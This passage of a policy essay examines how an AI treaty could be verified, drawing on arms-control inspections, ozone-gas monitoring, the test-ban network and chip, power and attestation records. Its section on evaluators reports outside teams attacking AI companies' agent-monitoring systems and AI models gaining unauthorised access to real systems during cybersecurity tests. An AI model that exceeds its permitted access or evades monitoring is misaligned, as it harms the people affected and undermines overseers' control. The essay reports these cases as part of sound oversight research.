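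Notices of planned tests would also keep the channel in use. When a real alert arrives, a duty officer who receives several notices a week will already know the format, the people at the other end and what normal traffic looks like. But a government could announce a test as cover for an attack, or a company could treat the announcement as permission. The rules should therefore require an alert whenever a test affects a system outside its declared limits, even if the sender gave notice of the test.

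## On-site inspection

A chip register or a notice of a test is a government's own account of what it is doing, which inspectors can check against what they find on site. Arms treaties have used four arrangements: inspectors who live beside a factory, a yearly quota of short-notice visits, routine visits by an international body, and visits that one government demands because it suspects another.

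### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors at one missile plant in the other's country. The Americans chose the plant at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. The Soviets chose the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made motors for the American Pershing II. The first 22 Soviet inspectors arrived on 2 July 1988, according to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, an account on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

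The inspectors concentrated on what left the plants. The treaty allowed them to patrol the perimeter, run their own monitoring equipment, watch the exits continuously and inspect certain departing railcars, according to FAS. In Utah, the Soviet team checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile, according to *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012). Length was a convenient test because it was easy to measure. It was not enough at Votkinsk, where the plant still made a legal missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The Americans were therefore also allowed to X-ray railcars and open a few missile canisters each year.

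Each government hosted the other's inspectors while sending its own, which gave it a reason to treat its visitors decently. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating the Soviet team in Utah. According to FAS, the host built the inspectors' housing and the visitors paid for it. The arrangement lasted 13 years, and the Americans then stayed at Votkinsk under START I until 2009.

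Resident inspectors are most useful where something bulky has to leave through a few known exits. Model weights can leave over a network, so posting inspectors at a developer's gate would achieve little. Inspectors would be more useful at the plants that make advanced chips, which are few and mostly belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. They could record the identifiers of departing chips and give the chip register a starting figure that didn't come from buyers. But China claims Taiwan as its territory, so even deciding who could invite the inspectors would be contentious.

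### A quota of short-notice visits

New START, signed in 2010, had no resident inspectors, but each side could make 18 inspections a year (US State Department, Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010). Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two inspections, at sites with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots.

Under New START, inspectors named the missile base they would inspect only after landing in the country, and the host then had to stop moving missiles in or out. On a Type One inspection, they picked one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads, but each one needed its own cover, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *New START Treaty*. This let inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design. Because the host didn't know which missile they would pick, it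 had to declare all of them correctly.

The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and they never resumed. In August 2022 Russia refused to readmit American inspectors, arguing that travel restrictions imposed after its invasion of Ukraine kept its inspectors out of the United States. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States later stopped admitting Russian inspectors as a countermeasure. For almost six of the treaty's 15 years, neither side inspected the other's bases. An AI treaty that relies on visits should guarantee visas and flights, or keep some inspectors permanently in each country.

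### Routine inspection by an international body

A treaty with many parties usually can't rely on each government inspecting all the others. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an article from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Much like auditors, its inspectors compare a plant's accounts with the nuclear material on site. They weigh and measure samples, check that nobody has broken the seals or tampered with the cameras since the last visit, and confirm that the plant's layout matches the declared one.

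The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as the threshold at which missing plutonium matters, because that is roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. AI inspectors have no such threshold for missing compute, and would need one to decide how thoroughly to search.

The OPCW, which inspects chemical plants, has about 100 inspectors. It gives at least 48 hours' notice before visiting a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals and 120 hours for Schedule 3, so the company can plan for the interruption. The convention prescribes these inspections for any plant above a certain size, so they imply no accusation, and a government can let inspectors in without seeming to admit wrongdoing.

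### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Routine inspection failed in Iraq because inspectors could see only part of the country's nuclear programme. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, to check the uranium it had declared. The inspection agreement focused on that material and gave inspectors little right to look elsewhere. Iraqi scientists were working in other buildings at Tuwaitha, and at secret sites, to enrich uranium for a bomb.

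The programme came to light in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. In June a team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment out of a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. That September, inspectors found documents describing the weapons programme. When the inspectors refused to hand them back, Iraqi troops held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days.

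The IAEA already had a right to demand "special inspections" of undeclared sites. It tried to use this right against North Korea in 1993, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency needed a way to visit such sites without provoking a crisis each time.

The Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, expanded what states must declare and where inspectors can go. States that accept it declare uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, research that involves no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can usually visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. They don't have to accuse the state of a violation first. According to Baker, this makes it politically much easier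 to investigate suspect sites, often ones that national intelligence agencies have pointed out to the inspectors.

More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force, but acceptance is voluntary. Iran, which had been applying one provisionally, stopped in 2021. Without a protocol, the IAEA can usually conclude only that a state has not diverted its declared nuclear material. A protocol can allow it to also conclude, after years of gathering evidence, that the state has no undeclared material.

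AI inspectors would face an acute form of the problem inspectors had in Iraq, because declared and undeclared work can share a building. An inspector who may examine only the declared training run could miss thousands of chips being used for something else. Access therefore has to cover the whole site from the start, including chips the owner says are idle or rented to other customers.

### Challenge inspections

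Under the CWC, any party can demand an inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. This rule is much stronger than the one in the nuclear test ban treaty, under which an inspection would need 30 of 51 votes to go ahead.

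No government has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. A government requesting one must name the site and explain its concern, which may expose a spy or reveal what its satellites can see. The accused state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside the site's perimeter. If they find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused state can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. The accused state can also demand an inspection in return.

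Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states don't request formal challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator. When evidence of chlorine attacks in Syria emerged in 2014, the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission instead. Russia, Syria's ally, later vetoed the renewal of a separate investigation that had blamed Syrian forces for several attacks. The longer states go without requesting a challenge inspection, the more hostile the first request will look. The right to request one may still deter some cheating, but nobody has tested whether it works.

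Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that in an AI treaty, an anomaly in computing data should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation. This is a good idea if the trigger is simple. An estimate of how many operations a site could have performed would be a poor trigger because chips' useful speed varies so much that honest companies would set off false alarms. A gap in the chip-day accounts, or a building that draws much more power than its declared chips need, would be harder to dispute.

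### Who inspects in 33 treaties

To find out how common each kind of inspector is, Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of arms control agreements. They examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties made between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95% of the mechanisms. In multilateral treaties, an international body does the work in 47%. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, analysed the same 99 mechanisms but counted 31 agreements. Their breakdown is as follows:

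| Who inspects | Bilateral treaties (61 mechanisms) | Multilateral treaties (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95% | 53% |
| An international body | 5% | 47%, of which 26% new bodies and 21% existing ones |

International bodies are common in multilateral treaties but far from universal. Chennery and colleagues found that they ran only 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall, but were responsible for nine of the 13 challenge inspection provisions. A neutral team's findings are harder to dismiss as propaganda, which matters most when one government has accused another. These figures count provisions on paper, including the CWC's unused challenge inspection provision, so they show what negotiators preferred rather than which inspectors caught more cheating.

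The strongest inspection rights appear in agreements between rivals. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, such as how deeply inspectors could look and whether a host could delay them. START I scored 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54. The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers weapons that might kill as many people, scored 19. The researchers chose the weights, so small differences mean little, but this gap is large. The paper attributes it mainly to politics, since Washington and Moscow had similar arsenals and each could demand the same access it gave.

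The United States and China might accept deeper inspections of their largest data centres from each other than from a body with 190 members. A wider agreement could then use an international inspectorate for everyone else. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would start with the international body, while Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments first oversee AI laboratories directly. Direct oversight seems easier to begin soon, though it would do little for countries that host no laboratory.

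Staffing an AI inspectorate would be difficult. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whereas a senior engineer working on frontier models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it generally limits service to seven years. But data-centre technicians and accountants can count chips and check electricity records, so the inspectorate would need highly paid specialists only to judge models and safety tests.

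The pace of change in AI is harder to plan for. The CWC's inspection procedures have lasted since 1997 because chemical weapons have hardly changed, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of AI capabilities at six to 24 months. A procedure for counting chips might stay useful for several cycles, but one for testing whether a model can help make a weapon might be out of date before inspectors are trained to use it.

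### The odds of finding a false declaration

Suppose a treaty covers 100 declared sites, five of which have filed false declarations, and inspectors visit 18 sites chosen at random. They miss all five only if every false site is among the 82 that they don't visit. The chance of this is 82/100 for the first false site, 81/99 for the second, and so on:

- Chance of missing all five: (82 × 81 × 80 × 79 × 78) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.36
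- Chance of visiting at least one: 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, or 64%

With only one false site, the chance that inspectors visit it falls to 18%. If the site remained false and inspectors drew a new sample each year, the chance would rise to 63% over five years. That might be soon enough for a missile that stays in service for decades, but an AI developer could train and replace several generations of models in that time.

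Inspectors also have to recognise a false site when they visit it. If they do so half the time, the chance of catching at least one of the five false sites falls from 64% to 38%. If there is only one false site, the chance of catching it falls to 9%. In the earlier simple model of deterrence, a government facing a 9% risk of discovery would need to lose more than 11 times what it gained by cheating. Training inspectors well can therefore be as valuable as paying for more visits. Even if inspectors always recognised a false site, they would need 37 visits a year instead of 18 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of five, and 90 visits to have the same chance of finding a single false site.

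Inspectors can do better than a random draw by using satellite images, tips and odd figures in the declarations to choose sites. They should still choose some sites at random, or a government could learn what attracts attention and avoid it. Under an AI treaty, inspectors could visit all of the largest data centres every year, because there are few of them, and a sample of the rest. Sampling cannot find an undeclared site, because the sample is drawn only from declared ones.

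Sampling works much better inside a building. If 1% of the entries in a data centre's chip register were wrong, a random check of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, whether the building held 20,000 chips or 200,000. A small team could do this in a few days.

### What inspectors could examine at an AI site

Inspectors at a data centre could begin by comparing the identifiers on that sample of chips with the register. They could then check the cables, because chips need very fast connections to train one large model together, whereas many smaller jobs can run without them. They could also compare the site's chip-day accounts with its electricity use and with the software records that show which customer's jobs ran on which machines. If the accounts list 5,000 idle chips but the power meter shows a full load for three weeks, inspectors could ask about the discrepancy.

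Inspectors would also need records of past training runs, which, unlike missiles on a base, leave little to see after they end. The treaty would have to oblige companies to keep records of their computing jobs for a set period, perhaps two years, and to store a copy where the staff running the jobs can't alter it. Otherwise, a company given even 24 hours' notice of an inspection might have time to delete the evidence.

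At the developer's offices, inspectors could check that safety tests took place as declared, repeat a few on the same version of the model, and interview the people who ran them. They could also look for incidents the developer had failed to report. These inspections would require much more access than counting chips does, and the developer would want managed access rules to protect its designs.

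Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready for such checks. She says that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Her objection is strong for judgements about risk, but weaker for simpler facts, such as how many chips are in a room or whether a company ran a particular test. Inspectors could start with these facts while researchers work on how to assess risk.

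### Evaluators inside AI companies

Private contracts have opened AI companies to outsiders more widely than any treaty has. OpenAI has let independent teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. In 2026, outsiders also began to examine the companies themselves. In February and March, the non-profit METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents. They spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system too, with a colleague from Redwood Research, and found new vulnerabilities in both systems, according to METR's *Updates*.

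On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators have Anthropic equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They resemble the inspectors at Votkinsk, except that they work inside the building and the arrangement isn't reciprocal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Instead, it shows the evidence to evaluators who can report their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

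Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Yet in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone placed at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule would make it harder for an evaluator to compare companies, which would be one of the main tasks of an international inspectorate.

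METR's work in October showed why access to private material matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

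That review predated the new access. It relied on one internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. The terms that applied in November improved the evaluators' position in some ways. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they saw extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. They published their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

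These terms let evaluators contradict the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. That would be harder between governments, because Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could accelerate other AI developers, and some of those developers might be based in the countries receiving an inspection report.

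Preparing for outside scrutiny can uncover incidents that an internal search missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the company's staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then extended its search to 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. It had overlooked the fourth incident rather than hidden it. An honest national authority could make the same mistake, so an inspection system has to catch accidental omissions as well as deliberate ones.

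Critics doubt that embedded evaluators can hold a company to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Amodei had compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR has disclosed the social ties itself, and its reviews have been critical, so the charge of bias looks weaker than the objection that METR lacks authority. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing its findings, but it can't compel the company to grant access or keep records.

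A treaty could supply that authority and take the choice of inspectors away from the company. It would also need rules on inspectors' nationality, since an American non-profit inspecting an American company would do little to reassure the Chinese government. The CWC offers a workable compromise. The OPCW sends each government a list of its inspectors, and the government may reject individuals in advance, but it can't object to a listed inspector once a visit to its territory has been announced. Governments could use a similar list to exclude someone who had recently worked for a rival developer, without being able to stop the inspection.

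## Monitoring that does not depend on the reporting state

Routine inspections rarely reveal a site that a government has left off its declaration. Monitors therefore need evidence that doesn't pass through the reporting state. Atmospheric scientists collect it by measuring gases in the air, and arms control officials have used satellites and seismometers.

### The return of CFC-11

Factories once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol banned its production worldwide from 2010, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and equipment still leaked the gas, but scientists expected the leaks to shrink each year.

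Scientists can estimate emissions of CFC-11 without relying on government reports. They calculate how much the atmosphere holds from concentrations measured at remote stations, and they know roughly how much sunlight destroys each year. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas and sunlight destroys 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, in a year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, people must have released 60,000 tonnes that year.

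Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Changes in air circulation in the upper atmosphere could have caused part of the slowdown, but accounting for them in models reduced the estimated rise in emissions by at most half. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a new source in the north. The rise did not look like leakage from old stocks, so the researchers concluded that it probably came from new, unreported production.

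A global total can't show where the gas comes from. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used two stations close to China, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. The stations recorded spikes in CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and the spikes grew after 2012. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia picked up signs of falling emissions in their regions, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The researchers then used weather data to simulate the paths of the plumes and estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for 40–60% of the global rise.

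The air measurements could not identify the industry responsible. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the *New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11, and the Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports that eastern China had also emitted more CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride, which can escape during the production of CFC-11, so factories there had probably made the gas as well as used it.

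By 2019, emissions from eastern China and global emissions had both fallen back to about their earlier levels. Publicity and police work helped, but both would have been less effective without a measurement that other governments could check. The main weakness was that the first paper on the rise appeared more than five years after it began.

### The HFC-23 gap

A similar discrepancy in another gas has lasted for a decade. HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, which is a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, parties must destroy the HFC-23 from factories that make HCFC-22 "to the extent practicable".

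The protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) compares what governments report with what scientists find in the air. The latest figures are in TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026):

| HFC-23 in 2024 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Generated as a by-product, according to the parties that reported it | 23,809 |
| Emitted by these and similar factories, according to the parties | 1,003 |
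| Emitted by other known sources, as estimated by TEAP | 500–2,500 |
| Emitted by all known sources | 1,500–3,500 |
| Emitted worldwide, calculated from air measurements | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

The difference is about 10,000 tonnes, which has the same warming effect as roughly 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. TEAP cannot explain it and has asked whether the parties' data cover every source. If all the unexplained gas came from the factories in the first row, they would be releasing about half of what they generate, while their governments report about 4%.

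Measurement error is an unlikely explanation. *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two methods agreed well from 1995 to 2014, differing by an average of only 700 tonnes a year. The gap opened in 2015 and grew as a few developing countries reported destroying more of the gas. A UN scheme that had paid factories to destroy HFC-23 lost its market at about the same time. Some plants may have stopped running their incinerators when the payments ended, but TEAP told the parties that any link would be speculative, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025).

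Estimates for all the regions that stations can observe add up to only 43% of global emissions. In 2023, measurements at Gosan implied that eastern China alone emitted about 5,600 tonnes, whereas China reported 900 for the whole country. That difference accounts for around 40% of the global gap between measured and reported emissions. There have been no estimates since 2019 for India, the United States, Russia, Mexico or Argentina, all of which make HCFC-22. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) questions why Argentina and India reported no by-product emissions for 2024, and Mexico almost none, when even well-run plants release some.

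The parties have responded mostly by asking for more information. At their 2025 meeting, one delegation wanted scientists to report in more detail on eastern China, but others objected to naming a region and the text was removed. The parties also set aside $100,000 for work on possible new monitoring sites. In Kigali in November 2026, they encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily and asked for further analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They could not agree on new stations, partly because they disagreed about how these would operate in the host countries.

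Differences in the rules probably explain much of the contrast with CFC-11. Almost any new production of CFC-11 broke the treaty, so a rise in emissions was strong evidence of a violation. Making HFC-23 as a by-product is legal, and no one has defined how much of it is "practicable" to destroy. The head of the Ozone Secretariat confirmed this in Inside Climate News's *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* and added that there are no specific targets for reducing the emissions. Independent data can show that a report is wrong, but they put less pressure on a government that can still argue it has kept the rule.

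### National technical means

Arms control relied on remote monitoring long before it had inspectors. In their 1972 agreements on long-range missiles and missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that each would monitor the other with its own satellites and sensors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or impede it through deliberate concealment. Satellites had been photographing both countries for more than a decade, so the agreements mainly gave legal protection to an existing practice.

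Later agreements required the monitored state to help. Under the INF Treaty, the Americans could ask the Soviet Union to open the shelter roofs at a mobile missile base and move the launchers outside. The base had six hours to comply, and a satellite could then photograph the base. This method was cheaper than sending inspectors and revealed little beyond the number and type of launchers.

The most important discovery under these rules came in 1983, when American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, and this one was deep inland. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft, admitted the violation only in 1989, and later dismantled the radar. The photographs showed within weeks that the building existed, but the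 argument over its purpose took six years, even though the treaty used location and direction to judge purpose.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interference with monitoring and seven against concealment in their database of arms control agreements, all in bilateral treaties. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), both multilateral, also forbid interference, so their suggestion that a multilateral treaty protecting such monitoring would be new goes slightly too far. An AI treaty could borrow wording that dozens of governments have already accepted.

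National technical means are less useful to the many states without spy satellites, which must trust a government that has them. That government may be wrong. In February 2003 the United States showed the UN Security Council satellite photographs of what it said were chemical weapons sites in Iraq, but searches after the invasion found no stockpiles.

### The test-ban network

The CTBT solves this problem by giving every participating state the same data. It provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world, and most of the stations are already running. Some stations use seismometers to detect vibrations in the ground, some use underwater microphones to detect explosions at sea, and some use sensors that detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Others sample the air for radioactive particles, and about half of these are also meant to detect radioactive gases. A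 data centre in Vienna combines the results and sends them to governments, which judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

Seismic stations can detect an explosion, and sensors for radioactive gas can provide evidence that it was nuclear. When North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon, in October 2006, more than 20 seismic stations detected the explosion, although it was smaller than a kiloton. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon consistent with a release from the test site. North Korea's second test, in 2009, was larger and produced a clear seismic signal, but the network detected no radioactive gas. Analysts still concluded that it was nuclear, because a conventional explosion of that size would have been very hard to stage in secret.

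Scientists spent two decades preparing for this network before the treaty existed. In 1976, when a full test ban looked unlikely, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could detect underground tests together. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral states such as Sweden, which had proposed the group. They let the diplomats decide whether to ban tests and worked on technical questions, such as how many stations a network needed and what format to use for exchanging data.

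The group also ran three large trials. In 1984, participating countries exchanged basic measurements, such as the time and strength of each signal, over the network that weather services use. In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings, which made it easier to locate events and tell earthquakes from explosions. In the third trial, which began in 1995, stations sent data continuously to a prototype centre near Washington. Governments were negotiating the treaty by then, so they could base its monitoring system on equipment already in use. The trials also gave them evidence of what the network could detect and where it was weak.

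Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that treaties inspected by an international body provide for remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as treaties in which the parties inspect each other. An international body can spread the cost of a permanent monitoring network over many members, and a government may more readily accept sensors on its territory if a neutral body runs them rather than a rival.

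### Buildings and electricity

AI development releases no distinctive substance like CFC-11 or xenon. Training a model uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does any other large computing job, and a finished model gives no outward sign. Remote monitoring can detect large-scale computing but not its purpose, and it works less well when the activity is small or spread over many places.

Large sites are hard to hide because they need so much power. An AI chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling, though the figure varies between models. For a site with 100,000 chips:

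- 100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140,000 kW, or 140 megawatts (MW)

A data centre that draws as much power as more than 100,000 American homes use on average usually needs its own substation, high-voltage lines and rows of cooling equipment, all of which satellites can photograph. Construction takes many months, so other governments would often see the site before it opened. Analysts outside government can do some of this work. The research group Epoch AI has used satellite images and building permits to estimate the power capacity of large data centres, partly by counting their cooling units.

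The reverse calculation is less exact. A site that draws 140 megawatts could hold 140,000 chips at 1 kilowatt each or 70,000 at 2 kilowatts. The equipment outside also shows only how much power a building could use, so the halls may be half empty. Infrared images could help by showing whether the cooling system is giving off heat. Meter readings would be better, but they come from the local power company, which the reporting state may control.

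A site with 10,000 chips would draw only 14 MW, no more than many factories, and one with 1,000 chips would draw 1.4 MW, about as much as a big office building. Satellite images would rarely be enough to identify either. Yet ten of the 14 MW sites, linked together, could replace a single site with 100,000 chips. A treaty that relied mainly on satellites would therefore provide close monitoring of the largest developers but could miss a project that was slower or more scattered.

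### Chip production and export records

Chip records could reveal hidden capacity through a calculation like the one for CFC-11. If the parties know how many advanced chips factories have made, they can subtract those that owners have declared or scrapped. Suppose manufacturers have shipped 3 million chips, and owners have declared 2.7 million and scrapped 100,000. The remaining 200,000 could fill two 140 MW sites. Analysts would then know how much capacity to look for in satellite images, though not where to find it, just as the global measurements of CFC-11 did not identify Shandong as a source. A remainder close to zero would be good evidence that no large secret data centre exists.

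Export records can provide an independent check on a state's reports because the few makers of advanced chips are usually in a different country from the buyer. A state that wanted to hide its chips would have to persuade foreign manufacturers and customs offices to hide them too. The records are less reliable after the first sale, since chips can be resold or smuggled to undocumented locations. China also makes its own AI chips, and other governments have no complete record of how many. The parties would have to rely on China's own reports for those chips unless inspectors were present at the factories. Chips sold before the treaty would be another source of error, so the first totals might be too uncertain to support an accusation.

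### Cloud records

Cloud companies keep records of who uses their computing power, and they can often tell whether thousands of chips are working together on one job, which suggests that the customer is training an AI model. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models with potentially dangerous uses. Such a rule would give one government information about developers in another country, even if that country reports nothing.

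Cloud records are only as independent as the company that holds them. Several of the largest developers own their data centres, so they have no outside provider. A state-owned cloud company might be unwilling to contradict its government. Cloud records also contain a great deal about customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI, so the parties would have to decide how much of this a foreign government could see.

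### Attestation

With attestation, the measurements would come from the chip itself. The manufacturer builds a secret digital key into each chip, and the chip uses this key to sign statements about itself, such as which software it has loaded. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a statement came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. Some AI chips on sale can already confirm in this way that they are running approved low-level software. Treaty monitoring would need much more, such as a trustworthy record of how long a chip had been in use and which other chips it had been used with.

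A chip's location is one of the simpler things to check. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area enough to show which region the chip is in, though rarely which building.

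Attestation would be the only method on this list that might reveal something about the work itself, but both sides would have to trust the hardware. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over possible "backdoor" security risks in a chip it sold to Chinese customers. Nvidia denied there were any. A government with such suspicions is unlikely to accept a foreign chip's reports about its own laboratories, and its rivals would be just as wary of a chip it had designed. Older chips without the necessary features would also remain in use for years.

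### Testing the methods before a treaty

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a Global AI Monitoring Network that would combine power-grid data, chip export records, patterns in cloud service use and data that companies volunteer. Combining sources makes sense because they fail in different ways. A hidden site might appear in export records but not in satellite images, or the reverse. However, they treat the data as available, although most of it belongs to companies and governments that have not agreed to share it. Satellite images are the exception, so they are the most practical place to start.

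Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to work on verification together. For example, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into those based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. It considers some methods more mature than others and calls for more research and testing that both countries can trust.

The Group of Scientific Experts, which began its work before states had agreed on what to ban, offers a model for these tests. In a first trial, data-centre owners in several countries could volunteer sites of different sizes. Teams from other countries would estimate each site's power use and number of chips from satellite images and whatever trade records they could get, and the owners would then disclose the true figures. After a few rounds, negotiators would know how large the errors were and below what size a site usually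 escaped notice. They could then set the threshold for declaring a data centre at a level that outsiders have some chance of checking.

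## Protecting secrets while proving compliance

Satellites and trade records can show that a large data centre exists, but finding out what its chips are doing usually requires the owner's cooperation. Cooperating reveals more than whether the owner is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this exposure is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when an agreement would leave both sides better off.

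### Two conditions for an agreement

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built a mathematical model of two states, one that could arm and one that wants to prevent it. In their model, monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, without giving the monitoring state so much military information that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

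Some invented numbers show how the deterrence condition works. Suppose a government gains 10 by cheating if nobody finds out, and loses 20 if somebody does. Here, unlike in the earlier model of honest reporting, a cheat who gets caught keeps none of the gain. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating doesn't pay when:

- 20*p* ≥ 10(1 − *p*), so *p* ≥ 1/3

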